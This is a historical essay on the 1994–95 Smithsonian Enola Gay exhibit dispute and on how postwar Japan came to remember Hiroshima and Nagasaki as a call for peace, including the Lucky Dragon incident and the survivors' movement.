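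Critics of the exhibit later blamed such unease on the Vietnam generation, but Linenthal traces it to the 1940s and finds it among conservatives too. Henry Luce, the founder of *Time*, wrote in 1948 that clearer surrender terms would have ended the war just as soon without the bomb. In 1958 an article in *National Review*, a conservative magazine, argued that the United States had sacrificed the people of both cities to strengthen its diplomacy against Russia. Alperovitz published a similar argument in 1965, and by the 1990s people assumed it was a left-wing idea.

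Former B-29 crewmen petitioned the museum to restore the Enola Gay and display it "proudly", and restoration began in 1984. Martin Harwit, a Czech-born astrophysicist who became the museum's director in 1987, also wanted to display it, but as part of an examination of strategic bombing. Many of his relatives had died in concentration camps, and as a soldier in the 1950s he had monitored hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. John Correll, the exhibit's leading critic, who edited the Air Force Association's journal, *Air Force Magazine*, quotes Harwit in *The Smithsonian and the Enola Gay* (2004) as saying that anybody who had seen such a bomb explode at fairly close range would never want it used on people.

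Harwit had some reason to think the public would accept a critical exhibit. In 1990 the museum had put new labels on its V-2, the rocket that Germany fired at Britain, Belgium and France. The labels described the forced labourers who died building it and the civilians it killed, and *The Washington Post* praised the change. But the V-2 was an enemy weapon, while many American veterans believed the atomic bombings had saved their lives.

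### What the first script contained

Tom Crouch, who headed the museum's aeronautics department, managed the exhibit team, and Michael Neufeld, a Canadian historian, was its lead curator. In the summer of 1993 Robert Adams, the Smithsonian's secretary (its head), objected to their plan. He wanted more about the losses Americans had suffered on the Pacific islands and expected in an invasion. Crouch wrote to Harwit that the museum could make veterans feel good or lead visitors to think about the consequences of the bombing, but "frankly, I don't think we can do both." Harwit thought it could do both. That spring Harwit had disappointed the mayor of Hiroshima, whose museum was to lend objects, by telling him the exhibit would not argue for abolishing nuclear weapons.

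On 12 January 1994, the curators finished their first script, the full plan for the exhibit's layout, objects, photographs and label texts. It had five parts. The shares below are based on the page numbers in History on Trial's *The Enola Gay Controversy*, an archive of the dispute at Lehigh University.

| Part | Share of pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A Fight to the Finish | 16% | The last months of the Pacific war, including Iwo Jima, Okinawa, kamikaze attacks and the firebombing of Japan |
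| The Decision to Drop the Bomb | 27% | The bomb project, the alternatives, diplomacy with the Soviet Union and the expected cost of an invasion |
| Delivering the Bomb | 31% | The Enola Gay itself, a bomb casing, and the training and missions of the crews |
| Ground Zero | 17% | Objects, photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| The Legacy of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 8% | The surrender, the Cold War, the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons |

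By page count, the airmen received almost twice as much attention as the people they bombed, but page counts are a poor guide to how an exhibit will feel. The curators' planning paper of July 1993 had called the Hiroshima and Nagasaki section the "emotional center". Visitors were to pass from a bright gallery into a "gloomy and oppressive" one, where victims would stare at them from life-size photographs. The objects included a schoolgirl's lunch box with her burned meal inside. Correll argued that a few words about Japanese atrocities could not balance an object like that, and he was surely right about how people look at exhibits.

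The curators were mostly cautious about the disputed history. They wrote that most scholars believed Truman saw the bomb chiefly as a way to shorten the war, and its effect on the Soviets as one more reason not to halt its use. They added that the alternatives were "more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time". The planning paper had been less careful and stated that probably neither the bomb nor an invasion had been needed.

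The advisory committee met on 7 February. Martin Sherwin feared that the exhibit would be too celebratory. Edwin Bearss, a Pacific combat veteran and former chief historian of the National Park Service, commended the curators for taking on the subject. Akira Iriye of Harvard, who missed the meeting, wrote that he saw nothing politically correct in the script. The Air Force's historian, Richard Hallion, called it a "most impressive piece of work" that needed only some "tweaking". He and a colleague also complained in writing that the script covered 1931 to 1941 in only four or five sentences and did not make clear enough that Japan was the aggressor.

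By April, Hallion was attacking the script in public. In August he told Crouch that his encouraging remarks had been a courtesy. Crouch answered that the museum had wanted an honest reading and that those remarks had contained no warning. Harwit later said the committee had served the museum badly because it spent its time on the decision to use the bomb and overlooked the other parts.

### "A war of vengeance"

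Two sentences in the first part did the museum the most harm. The curators wrote that for most Americans the war against Japan differed from the one against Germany and Italy because it was "a war of vengeance", and that for most Japanese it was "a war to defend their unique culture against Western imperialism".

These two sentences came in the middle of a longer text, in which the curators stated who had started the war before describing how each side saw it. They began with Japan's expansion, "marked by naked aggression and extreme brutality", and listed the massacre at Nanking in 1937, the abuse of prisoners and forced labourers, and experiments on human beings. After the two sentences, the curators explained that the Japanese fought on because they feared unconditional surrender would destroy their culture. They added that, to the Allies, this suicidal resistance justified the harshest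 measures.

Even so, the wording was bad. Nothing in the sentence about the Japanese marks it as their own view, so a visitor could easily have read it as the museum's. Goldberg thought it needed "a little refining". The museum drafted a press statement calling the passage clumsy and inaccurate, but never released the statement.

Neufeld rewrote the sentences that spring. In his new version, Americans were fighting to defeat "a vicious aggressor" and to punish Japan for Pearl Harbor and its treatment of prisoners, while for most Japanese, a war of conquest had become a battle to save their nation from destruction. He kept the idea that Americans wanted revenge, in milder words, so the real correction was to the description of Japanese motives. Few readers learned of it, because journalists and politicians kept quoting the original for months.

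Some of the quotations were wrong. *The Wall Street Journal* accused the curators of romanticising kamikaze pilots as "youths, their bodies overflowing with life". The curators were quoting one of the pilots, and the newspaper left out the end of the passage, where he says that the men were waiting to die and could no longer refuse.

### The campaign

On 31 January 1994 Harwit sent the script to the Air Force Association and asked it not to circulate the text. The association, whose members include serving and retired Air Force personnel, had already objected to the planning paper. It released a long attack by Correll on 15 March and published the magazine version in April. Harwit considered this a breach of trust. Correll answers that the magazine had worked from a different copy, which unnamed sources had supplied two weeks before Harwit's arrived.

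Air Force Magazine's *War Stories at Air and Space* quoted the vengeance passage and objected to the number of women, children and damaged religious objects in the scenes from the two cities. It also reported that one of the museum's advisers found the treatment of the Enola Gay too celebratory. Most of the newspaper coverage that followed was cruder. According to Linenthal, few journalists had read the whole script, and hardly any knew that Americans had been arguing about the bombings since 1945.

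The association's head of media relations, Jack Giese, described its publicity work to a reporter, whom Harwit quotes at length in *Former Museum Head on Enola Gay Furor*. Giese's staff made about a hundred copies of the first script and sent out four or five couriers a day in August 1994. They reduced their case to one page of phrases such as "Tell history the way history happened". Harwit argues that a museum with 280 employees could not compete with veterans' organisations that had six million members combined. The museum could not hire publicists or give money to election campaigns, and it had to hand over its internal papers under the Freedom of Information Act, while the association could keep its own private.

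These handicaps were only part of the explanation. Linenthal calls the Smithsonian's public response "virtually nonexistent". Harwit insists that he gave interviews on many days, sometimes two or three a day, and also wrote articles. Giese, who appeared with him on the *Today* show, thought Harwit got no points across because he was "doing a rational discussion".

Photographs became the critics' favourite evidence. In April the association analysed the script's contents for congressional staff. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that in August two dozen members of Congress called the exhibit "anti-American" because it had more pictures of Japanese casualties than of American ones. In September, after two revisions, Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas said there were still more than twice as many photographs of Japanese suffering as of American.

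The fair ratio depends on the subject. A large surplus of Japanese victims would distort an exhibit about the Pacific war, but would be hard to avoid in one about the bombing of two Japanese cities. Neufeld argued that if the museum set pictures of Pearl Harbor and Nanking against pictures of Hiroshima, visitors would conclude that the United States had bombed Hiroshima in revenge, for which there was very little evidence. Edward Drea, an army historian who thought the second script was an improvement, asked whether the museum had no photographs of Japanese men.

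### Five drafts

On 16 April 1994 Harwit sent the curators a memo that his critics soon obtained. He wrote that, on a second reading, "we do have a lack of balance" and that much of the criticism was understandable. Museum officials were still publicly calling the criticism unfair. Harwit appointed six people, including three retired Air Force officers, to review the script. This "Tiger Team" met for four hours on each of five nights. It found the script "too sympathetic to Japanese, too harsh on Americans", and recommended removing some of the most graphic photographs.

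The second script, dated 31 May, had a new opening section on the war in Asia since 1937, with photographs of Pearl Harbor and of the Bataan Death March, on which many American and Filipino prisoners died. It gave the number of sailors killed by kamikaze pilots and included a picture of a mother who had lost three sons. The first script was called "The Crossroads", and its subtitle mentioned both the end of the war and the start of the Cold War. The new title, "The Last Act: The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II", dropped the Cold War.

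By August the museum had carried out 30 of the Tiger Team's 42 recommendations in full and seven in part. Several military historians were now satisfied. Wayne Dzwonchyk, of the Joint Chiefs' history office, called the result a "total capitulation" to the Air Force. Luanne Smith, a retired naval commander who coordinated the military's comments, reported that opponents were stirring up veterans by quoting the first draft, which had since been replaced. She doubted that the association would accept any script, because it feared that showing the horror of nuclear weapons would revive public opposition to them.

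Correll denies this. He writes that the association did not object to critical or even controversial treatment, and points out that his magazine had reported more than once that Hap Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, thought the bombs unnecessary. But the association declined Harwit's invitation in August to go through the text line by line, saying the faults were structural. A third script followed on 31 August, and two more on 3 and 26 October.

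### The Senate and the American Legion

Kassebaum introduced a non-binding resolution about the exhibit on 19 September 1994, and the Senate passed it unanimously four days later. *Senate Resolution 257* (1994), printed in the Congressional Record, called the script "revisionist and offensive to many World War II veterans" and asked that any display of the Enola Gay show "appropriate sensitivity" towards those who had served.

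The preamble went further than the request, stating as fact the necessity account, that the Enola Gay had helped bring the war to a "merciful end" that saved American and Japanese lives. No senator voted against the resolution. It also cited a law requiring the Smithsonian to portray the valour of the armed forces as an inspiration to later generations. Linenthal notes that Congress had written this provision for a proposed armed forces museum. Under the 1946 act that founded it, the air museum was to commemorate the development of aviation and provide material for its study.

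By then the Smithsonian had turned to the American Legion, a veterans' organisation with 3.1 million members. Officials hoped that the Air Force Association, with only about 180,000, "would have to defer to such giants". Air Force Magazine (1996) called this calculation bizarre. The Legion's executive committee had condemned the exhibit in May, but at its September convention the Legion agreed to withhold final judgement if it could see every text, film and catalogue in advance. Its representatives then went through the script with the museum line by line.

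These talks changed the exhibit more than the earlier revisions had. The October scripts had no panels on historical controversies, fewer photographs of Japanese victims, and a section on the bomb's legacy that had been cut to little more than a page. Harwit justified dropping the panels by saying that the evidence for Truman's wish to end the war quickly was equally clear.

### The historians' protest

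Goldberg had resigned from the advisory committee on 10 September, writing that the museum was casting aside fifty years of scholarship. Other historians were slower to react. On 16 November a group of them signed a letter to the new secretary, I. Michael Heyman, a former chancellor of the University of California, Berkeley. They objected to the "historical cleansing" of the script and to its silence about a large body of archival evidence. (Linenthal counts forty signatories and the association forty-eight.)

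The next day a delegation that included Bernstein and Alperovitz met museum staff and asked them to restore the photographs of victims and the doubts that Admiral Leahy and General Eisenhower had expressed after the war. The delegation also wanted material on protests against the bombings, on nuclear testing and on Japan's peace movement, some of which would have moved the exhibit further from the veterans' position than the first draft had been. The protest achieved little because the museum had nothing to gain politically by giving way to historians. When scholars later complained about the cancellation, Heyman asked where they had been while the Smithsonian was under attack.

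### The letter of 9 January

In November 1994 William Detweiler, the Legion's national commander, said the main disagreement was over how many lives the bombs had saved. By then the museum had rewritten its label on the subject three times. All the numbers below are for American losses.

| Version | Cost of an invasion, as the label gave it |
|---|---|
| January 1994 | Half a million deaths is probably too high. At Okinawa's rate of loss, Kyushu would have cost 268,000 casualties, including about 50,000 dead. |
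| May 1994 | As before, with a staff estimate of about 40,000 dead for both planned landings. |
| August 1994 | Estimates ranged from 30,000 to 500,000. At Okinawa's rate, 67,000 would have died. |
| October 1994 | Casualties might have reached a million, including up to 250,000 deaths. |
| January 1995 | The Kyushu estimate is 63,000 casualties. Truman's higher figures date from after the war, and their origin is uncertain. |

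The museum's public relations director and an exhibit editor, not the curators, wrote the October version after the talks with the Legion. The label also put Japanese losses at five times American losses.

Bernstein then pointed the museum to the entry in Leahy's diary that gives Marshall's estimate of 63,000. Neufeld suggested a small change of wording, but in mid-December Harwit and his assistant, Steven Soter, rewrote half the label. Neufeld asked whether the Legion should see it first, and Harwit said no. "This is suicidal," Neufeld told colleagues. On 9 January 1995 Harwit sent the new text to Hubert Dagley of the Legion, explaining that the old one had rested on a misunderstanding and inviting comments.

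The association's chronology describes the change as a 75 percent cut, made after the Smithsonian had promised no more alterations without consultation. Goldberg, who gives the negotiated figure as 229,000, agrees that Harwit broke his word but dates the promise to 9 January. Dagley said that the Legion could no longer be sure the exhibit it approved would be the one that opened. The letter ended the talks because a line-by-line agreement was little use to the Legion if the Smithsonian could change a line alone, and this was the line the Legion cared about most.

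It is less certain whether Harwit's letter also doomed the exhibit. On 4 January, five days before the letter, Detweiler had already recommended that the Legion "actively oppose" the exhibit and press for the aircraft to go to another owner. Harwit concluded that the Legion had been looking for a way out, which the date of the recommendation supports, and his letter gave the Legion a grievance that anyone could understand.

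The new label did not attack Truman. It ended by stating that for him "even the lowest of the casualty estimates was unacceptable", and that he used the bomb to prevent an invasion and save lives. The figure of 63,000 was not clearly the better one, since it covered only Kyushu and rested on one ambiguous diary entry. Richard Kohn, a former chief of Air Force history who chaired another of the museum's committees, had warned Harwit in June 1994 that arguing over such numbers "trivializes the business". He wrote that everybody at the time had expected terrible losses, and that the museum should explain why. The museum might have done better to take his approach, which would have avoided endorsing any total.

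### Cancellation and the smaller display

On 18 January Detweiler met Heyman, and said afterwards that Heyman had told him he could not cancel the exhibit. The Legion demanded its cancellation that day, and the Air Force Association did the same two days later. On 24 January, 81 members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, called for Harwit's dismissal. The curators drafted an open letter defending the exhibit but did not send it, apparently because Harwit did not want them to, according to History on Trial.

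Heyman cancelled the exhibit on 30 January. He said that the Smithsonian had made "a basic error" in combining a historical treatment of atomic weapons with commemorating an anniversary, when veterans and their families were not looking for analysis. He may well have believed this, but Republicans had just taken control of Congress, and WETA quotes a representative who told him that the Smithsonian would get no money if it had controversies like this. The script had not changed in the twelve days since he met Detweiler, but the political pressure had grown a great deal.

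Harwit resigned on 2 May, writing that nothing less would satisfy the museum's critics. According to the association's chronology, he resigned at Heyman's request, while Correll later wrote that he was fired. Harwit and Heyman had also fallen out over a reception Harwit had planned to honour the curators. Later that month a Senate committee held hearings on the Smithsonian's management, where Senator Ted Stevens argued that the museum's charter did not authorise it to take up contentious history.

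The replacement opened on 28 June 1995. Visitors saw the front of the fuselage, a short text, newspaper headlines from August 1945 and a video about the crew and the restoration. When a reporter asked why the display left out the destruction of Hiroshima, Heyman said he had decided "to leave it more to the imagination". Protesters poured human blood and ashes on the aircraft. Almost four million people had visited the display by the time it closed in May 1998. Correll reports that this was a record for a special exhibition at the museum and that visitors' comments were overwhelmingly favourable. The attendance shows that a great many people wanted to see the Enola Gay, but not how they would have responded to a fuller account of what the aircraft did.

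### The case for each side

The veterans' best argument was about their own survival and had little to do with casualty estimates. Many of them had been waiting to invade Japan and had believed for fifty years that the bomb saved their lives. Preble Stolz, a law professor who took part in an internal review of the affair, thought that the museum had never considered what it was asking of them. He wrote that treating the bombing as morally doubtful meant asking these men "to consider the possibility that their life was not worth living". Dagley said that in the press's version of the script, veterans read that they owed their lives to racism and treachery.

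They also had a strong argument about context, because the script concentrated on 1945 and so showed Japan mainly while its cities were burning. A critic in the Los Angeles Times (1994) pointed out that many of the museum's visitors were children who knew almost nothing about the war and could not fill in the earlier years themselves. The complaint was more than a campaign tactic by the association. Adams had said something similar in 1993, as had Hallion in his written critique, and the Tiger Team and Harwit himself came to agree. According to Kirkus Reviews, Kohn also concluded that the planned exhibit was not balanced, although he regretted its loss.

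None of this shows that veterans knew better than historians whether the bomb had been necessary. Goldberg discusses Grayford Payne, who was a prisoner of the Japanese for more than three years. The commander of Payne's camp had posted an order to shoot all prisoners as soon as Americans landed in Japan. Goldberg argues that Payne's testimony is vital evidence about the camps, but that Payne could not have known from there what ministers in Tokyo were saying to each other.

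The historians' case is strongest for the period after August 1994. By then the museum had corrected most of the faults its own reviewers had found. It then had to negotiate with an outside group whose approval decided whether the exhibit would open, while Congress, which controlled the budget, had endorsed one answer to the main historical question. Goldberg compared this "thought control" to McCarthyism. Dagley maintained that the Legion had censored nothing and wanted only an accurate exhibit that included people who believed the bomb had saved them. But the October script no longer mentioned that there was a controversy. Some of the exhibit's opponents also openly wanted more than accuracy. Representative Peter Blute did not want 16-year-olds to leave the museum "thinking badly about the U.S."

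The veterans were largely right about the first script, but the historians were right to object to how the dispute ended. A public museum must answer to the public, and Congress may decide what to fund, but what the evidence from 1945 shows should not be settled by vote or negotiation.

Linenthal doubts that any revision could have satisfied both groups. The curators had made the debate over the decision to drop the bomb the exhibit's intellectual focus and the suffering in Hiroshima its emotional focus, so the sacrifices of American servicemen were not central to it. Timing also mattered. In 1980, when many Americans feared nuclear war, Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican who believed the bomb had saved his life, helped bring objects and graphic photographs from Hiroshima's peace museum to a Senate office building. His exhibit showed some of the same kinds of material that Congress found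 offensive fourteen years later, but it did not coincide with an anniversary of the victory or include the Enola Gay.

### The whole aircraft, and new federal pressure

In December 2003 the museum put the fully assembled Enola Gay on permanent display at its new annex near Dulles Airport in Virginia. The label described it as the most sophisticated propeller-driven bomber of the war and the first with pressurised crew compartments. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Ugly History Hides in Plain Sight* asked whether schoolchildren needed a field trip to learn the plane's wingspan and top speed, and whether there wasn't something more important for them to know about it. The dispute briefly resumed, but the museum kept the aircraft on display. Correll approved of the new approach, which he saw as a return to the museum's mission of collecting, preserving and displaying aircraft.

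Federal pressure on the Smithsonian has since become much broader. On 12 August 2025 the White House named the National Air and Space Museum among eight museums whose contents it would review first. According to collectSPACE's *White House extends Smithsonian review to include Air and Space* (2025), officials asked for the text of every label on display within 30 days, and later for educational materials and records of outside partnerships. They expected the museums to begin replacing "divisive or ideologically driven language" by the end of the year. Tsioulcas's *Today is the Smithsonian's deadline to give thousands of documents* (2026) describes a further deadline in January 2026.

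The White House has concentrated on other museums. On 4 July 2026 it published a 162-page report on the National Museum of American History, in which it accused the Smithsonian of "extreme political activism" (ABC News, 2026, *In scathing report, White House accuses Smithsonian of presenting 'a radical view'*). *White, patriarchal and Christian* (Stoilas, 2026) treats the report as part of an effort to shape the country's history and culture. Later that month President Trump ordered signs directing visitors to the report's findings (Hallas, 2026, *Trump orders warnings signs be put in front of Smithsonian*), and in late September he was still planning to install them (MacGillis, 2026, *How the Smithsonian became the latest front in Trump's culture war*). The Smithsonian has repeatedly denied changing exhibits under pressure (Fortune, 2025). It did remove references to Trump's two impeachments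 from a display on the presidency, but a spokesman said they had only ever been temporary.

There is no sign so far that the review has altered the Enola Gay's display. collectSPACE mentioned the museum's exhibits on climate change and on African Americans in aviation as ones that might be at risk, but not the bomber. The bomber's label is about pressurised compartments, which gives reviewers little to object to. A museum that wanted to revive the 1994 plan would face a harder task than Harwit did, because the White House now routinely asks for draft plans and label texts before any veterans' group has complained.

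## How did Japan come to remember the bombings as a call for peace?

In 1993, Hiroshima's mayor hoped the Smithsonian would argue for abolishing nuclear weapons, the same message his city gave its visitors. That message took almost ten years after the bombings to spread in Japan, where it now seems the natural one to draw from them. Hiroshima's leaders adopted it partly because they needed money, and a national movement formed around it only in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat.

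### The emperor's explanation

Emperor Hirohito gave his subjects the first official explanation in his surrender message, broadcast by radio on 15 August 1945. He told them that the enemy's cruel new bomb had killed many innocent people, and that fighting on would lead to the "obliteration of the Japanese nation" and "the total extinction of human civilization". By accepting the Allied terms, he meant to "pave the way for a grand peace for all the generations to come". The English text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Imperial Rescript, August 14, 1945* (1945), already contains most of the later account: innocent victims, a danger to all humanity and a duty to make peace.

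Hirohito was less open about the war itself. He said Japan had fought to preserve itself and keep East Asia stable, and had not wanted territory. He mentioned the Soviet Union only as one of the governments whose terms he was accepting.

In *Entangled Memories*, a comparison of Japanese and Israeli memory, Zwigenberg (2015) points out that this explanation gave Japan's leaders an excuse for their defeat and later let some peace activists claim that Japan had won a moral victory by suffering the bomb. It also suited the Americans, who wanted to believe that the bomb had brought peace. Both national memories therefore began with the same disputed claim, that the bomb ended the war.

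Orr (2001) argues in *The Victim as Hero*, the first systematic history of Japanese "victim consciousness" (*higaisha ishiki*), that Japan's postwar elites and the American occupiers together promoted the idea that militarists had deceived the emperor and his people. Victim consciousness is the habit of remembering the war chiefly as something the Japanese people suffered. According to a review of Orr's book in The Japan Times, American psychological warfare specialists were encouraging this habit even before the surrender, hoping to turn people against their government. The occupiers continued to encourage it because they thought it would make the country easier to govern. They had also decided to keep Hirohito on the throne, which was easier to justify if a small "military clique" had caused the war.

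Japanese progressives also helped shape this memory because they wanted the public to reject the wartime state. People whose leaders had tricked them into war could see themselves as its victims, and the dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki seemed to fit that description best.

### How Hiroshima became a city of peace

Hiroshima's officials did not set out to build a memorial city. *Rethinking “Peace” of Hiroshima* (Kwon, 2023) traces the argument over what should replace the ruins. In December 1945 the mayor told the city assembly that Hiroshima should become a city of "production and trade". The next year the local newspaper, the *Chugoku Shimbun*, held an essay competition about the city's future. The winner, the poet and survivor Sankichi Toge, imagined a green city of 300,000 people with no memorial to the dead. Others wanted to leave the ruins alone. Tomiko Takara, the deputy mayor of nearby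 Kure, proposed keeping "miles and miles of ruins" as a cemetery and building the new city somewhere else. The *Chugoku Shimbun* had already denounced such ideas as shameless.

Kwon thinks Japan came to remember the bombings as a call for peace because Hiroshima needed money to rebuild. The war had damaged 215 Japanese cities, and the national government expected each of them to pay for its own rebuilding. In a 1946 poll, half of respondents named cost as the biggest obstacle to reconstruction. Hiroshima needed to show that its case was special. In 1947 its mayor, Shinzo Hamai, argued that the atomic bomb had made the city's damage unique, and that Hiroshima was a monument to the return of peace because this damage had helped end the war. Two years later a national law made Hiroshima a "Peace Memorial City", and government assistance followed.

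The need for money explains why officials took up the idea of peace, but not where the idea came from. A businessman, Ichio Kuwahara, had proposed a cemetery at the centre of a "birthplace of world peace" as early as November 1945, and the city held its first 6 August ceremony in 1946. The occupiers had little reason to object because, as Zwigenberg notes, Hiroshima presented itself as a modern city devoted to reconciliation. But in 1950, with the Korean War under way, the city's public safety committee banned the ceremony on orders from occupation headquarters.

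The Peace Memorial Park covers a district where 2,600 people once lived. Its main axis runs from the ruined Atomic Bomb Dome, through the cenotaph for the victims, to the museum. Zwigenberg sees this as a journey from destruction to rebirth, though he adds that visitors can walk it in the other direction and end with destruction.

Hiroshima nearly lost the dome, which had been an exhibition hall for the prefecture's industry. Hamai said in 1951 that it was not worth the cost of keeping. In 1965 he told a newspaper that some survivors could not bear to look at it, and that he had left the decision to public opinion. The city assembly eventually voted to save the dome, and donations from across Japan paid for the work. UNESCO listed it as a World Heritage Site in 1996, over American objections.

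### The cenotaph's missing subject

The cenotaph's inscription has caused more argument than anything else in the park. Tadayoshi Saika, a professor at Hiroshima University, wrote it in 1952. Kwon's translator renders it literally as "Please rest peacefully / Will not repeat the wrong". Japanese sentences often leave out the subject, and this one does not specify who did the wrong or who is promising not to repeat it. The official English version adds a "we" in "for we shall not repeat the evil".

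Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge who had found all the defendants not guilty at the Tokyo war crimes trial, objected within months. He assumed that the missing subject was the Japanese, and pointed out that they had not dropped the bomb. If the "wrong" meant the war, he blamed that on Western conquest in Asia, not on Japan. Saika replied that the people of Hiroshima were speaking as citizens of the world, and that nobody with such a narrow view had any right to address the dead.

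Japanese nationalists took up Pal's complaint. In 1969 Fusao Hayashi, who had written a book defending Japan's war, suggested dumping the cenotaph and the dome in the Seto Inland Sea. A group formed the next year to have the inscription replaced. The mayor, Setsuo Yamada, answered that its subject was all of humanity, and in 1983 the city put up a sign with a similar explanation. The dispute continued, and in 2005 a young man vandalised the part of the inscription about the "wrong".

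Saika's wording has the advantage that anyone can make the promise, including an American. Kwon argues that it also helped Hiroshima avoid two awkward subjects. People who held the United States responsible for the bomb would soon have had to discuss Japan's responsibility for the war, and a pledge by all humanity raised neither.

Zwigenberg (2015) is harsher in *Hiroshima (Nagasaki) and the politics of commemoration*, the introduction to his book on the city. He describes a film at the museum entrance that opened with the information that a nuclear bomb "was dropped" on Hiroshima, without mentioning who dropped it. He thinks this makes the bombing look like a natural disaster, and he borrows the historian Carol Gluck's name for such accounts, "history in the passive voice". That description is fair to the film but fits the inscription less well. Pal and the nationalists were angry because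 they read Saika's words as a Japanese confession.

### The fishing boat

Until 1954, Hiroshima's message had only a limited following in the rest of Japan, partly because occupation censors had kept much of what survivors knew out of print. But no mass movement began when the occupation ended in 1952. Many other cities had their own dead to mourn, and most people had no personal reason to fear an atomic bomb.

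That changed after 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. *Radiation exposure at Bikini Atoll* (Nishimoto, 1995) describes what happened to the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a wooden tuna boat with 23 men aboard, about 160 kilometres to the east. Crew member Matashichi Oishi remembered a ball of light, a great roar some minutes later, and then white ash that fell like snow and stung his eyes while the men hauled in their lines. On the way home, the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, took out an article about the atomic bombings and guessed what they had seen. Oishi recalled that the crew knew "next to nothing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki".

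Scientists soon found radioactivity in tuna and in rain falling on Japan. By the end of the year officials had confirmed contamination on 856 fishing boats, and 486 tons of tuna had gone to waste. Kuboyama died in September, aged 40. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations, a history of science magazine, that the test made people realise they could encounter fallout in their food, water and air, far from any target. Orr writes that the incident allowed all Japanese people "to experience hibakusha victimhood as their own". (*Hibakusha* are people who survived the atomic bombings or were exposed to their radiation.) That November the film *Godzilla*, in which a hydrogen bomb test wakes a monster that destroys Tokyo, sold 9.61 million tickets.

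Japan's government did not share the public's anger. In April the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, called the tests necessary for the security of free nations and said he had no intention of asking for a halt. *How Japan Learned About*, an article in *The Asia-Pacific Journal*, cites a poll in which only 2 percent of people approved of nuclear testing unconditionally. In January 1955 the two governments settled the matter without resolving legal responsibility, and the United States paid two million dollars in "consolation money".

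### The petition

Five hundred fishmongers and sushi dealers, whose customers had vanished, met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and decided to collect signatures against hydrogen bombs and demand compensation. A month later, a petition group formed in Suginami, a district of Tokyo. In the best-known account, housewives there began the petition and carried it around in their shopping baskets, but Nishimoto (1995), in *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, calls this lore. Kenichi Sugawara, who chaired the Tsukiji meeting, had a fish shop in Suginami and had learned to organise in the illegal labour movement before the war. Some of the women also had experience, having supported the Stockholm Appeal, an earlier international petition against atomic weapons.

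The women did make the campaign enormous. They met at a community centre run by Kaoru Yasui, a professor of international law, where they had been studying how the war began. In May 1954 they founded a council with Yasui as its chair. Yasui refused to call the campaign part of the "peace movement", because people associated that phrase with left-wing resistance to the occupation. He wanted a petition that anyone could sign, and conservatives, trade unionists and parents' associations joined. Within a month 265,000 people, or 68 percent of the district's population, had signed. The national total passed 20 million by the end of the year and reached 32.59 million in 1955, more than a third of Japan's population.

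An alliance this broad could not have agreed about the war. Orr calls the movement "self-indulgently silent on Japan's agency in the war", and The Japan Times' reviewer sees Yasui's decision to include everyone as the critical step. The movement was silent, but the criticism is a little harsh on Yasui. He was trying to stop tests that were still going on, and far fewer people would have signed a petition that also assigned blame for 1941.

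The campaign at first overlooked the survivors of the atomic bombs. Heiichi Fujii, who ran a lumber company in Hiroshima and had lost his father and younger sister in the bombing, complained that it focused only on banning weapons. When he proposed a world conference in Hiroshima, a member of the local committee warned that survivors would "stir up a fuss". Fujii got medical and financial help for survivors onto the agenda, took charge of the money when nobody else would, and helped arrange for delegates to stay in private homes, where they could hear survivors' stories face to face.

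The World Conference Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs met in August 1955, and people remembered it for the survivors' testimony. Zwigenberg writes that pacifists had discovered the emotional force of a witness, and survivors were soon travelling abroad to represent the movement. The fishermen whose exposure to fallout had started the movement received much less attention. *Tuna Fisheries and Thermonuclear Tests, 1954–1963*, a study of the industry, describes them as invisible in the mainstream movement. One of them, Oishi, opened a laundry in Tokyo and kept away from the campaign for years.

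The movement had been united in 1955, but in the 1960s the Socialist and Communist parties fought for control of it and split it. Yasui resigned as its leader in 1963.

### Survivors against their own government

Survivors founded their own national organisation on 10 August 1956, at the second world conference, in Nagasaki. It is called the Japan Confederation of A- and H-Bomb Sufferers Organizations, usually shortened to Nihon Hidankyo. Fujii became its first secretary general. Ichiro Moritaki, a philosopher at Hiroshima University, became co-chair and read out its founding message, in which the survivors resolved to "save humanity from its crisis" through their experiences, "while at the same time saving ourselves". *Nobel peace laureate Nihon Hidankyo's long-cherished desire to "save humanity"* (Kanazaki, 2024) stresses how poor many survivors were and how much discrimination they faced.

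The second half of that sentence was as important as the first. Shimotaka reports in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* that the banners in the hall demanded state compensation as well as a ban on the bombs. Survivors had received almost no help for ten years. Nihon Hidankyo's *About Hidankyo* explains that Japan had given up its right to claim damages from the United States in the 1951 peace treaty. Survivors could therefore expect no help from Washington, so they turned to the Japanese government.

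Parliament passed a law in 1957 that gave recognised survivors free medical care, and later laws added allowances. But successive governments treated this as welfare for people with unusual health problems. They did not accept that the state owed its citizens damages, because they held that the whole nation had to endure the war's sacrifices equally. The first demand in Terumi Tanaka's *Nobel Prize lecture* (2024) was that "the State which started and carried out the war" should compensate the victims. Tanaka was 13 when the bomb killed five of his relatives in Nagasaki. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center quotes another survivor, who wept when Tanaka repeated that the government had done nothing to compensate for the dead.

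Hidankyo bases this demand for compensation on the view that the Japanese state started the war. That complicates what critics often suggest, which is that people in Japan mourn the bombings to avoid thinking about who started the war.

Orr compares the survivors' campaign for compensation with those of landlords who had lost their land in the occupation's reforms and settlers who had lost everything when they returned from Japan's colonies. All three groups said their sacrifice had served the new, peaceful Japan, which is why Orr calls the victim a hero. The landlords and settlers also had many votes to offer the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The atomic bomb survivors had the most trouble of the three getting additional help.

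### "The only A-bombed nation"

A phrase from the same years, describing Japan as the only nation to have suffered atomic bombs, turned the survivors' experience into the nation's. Kwon finds it in a January 1955 report by the national petition council and in parliament that April, when a minister used it after returning from a conference of Asian and African states. The phrase became common in the 1980s. Members of parliament used it 70 times in 1981, and the Communists used it about as often (21 times) as the Liberal Democrats (24).

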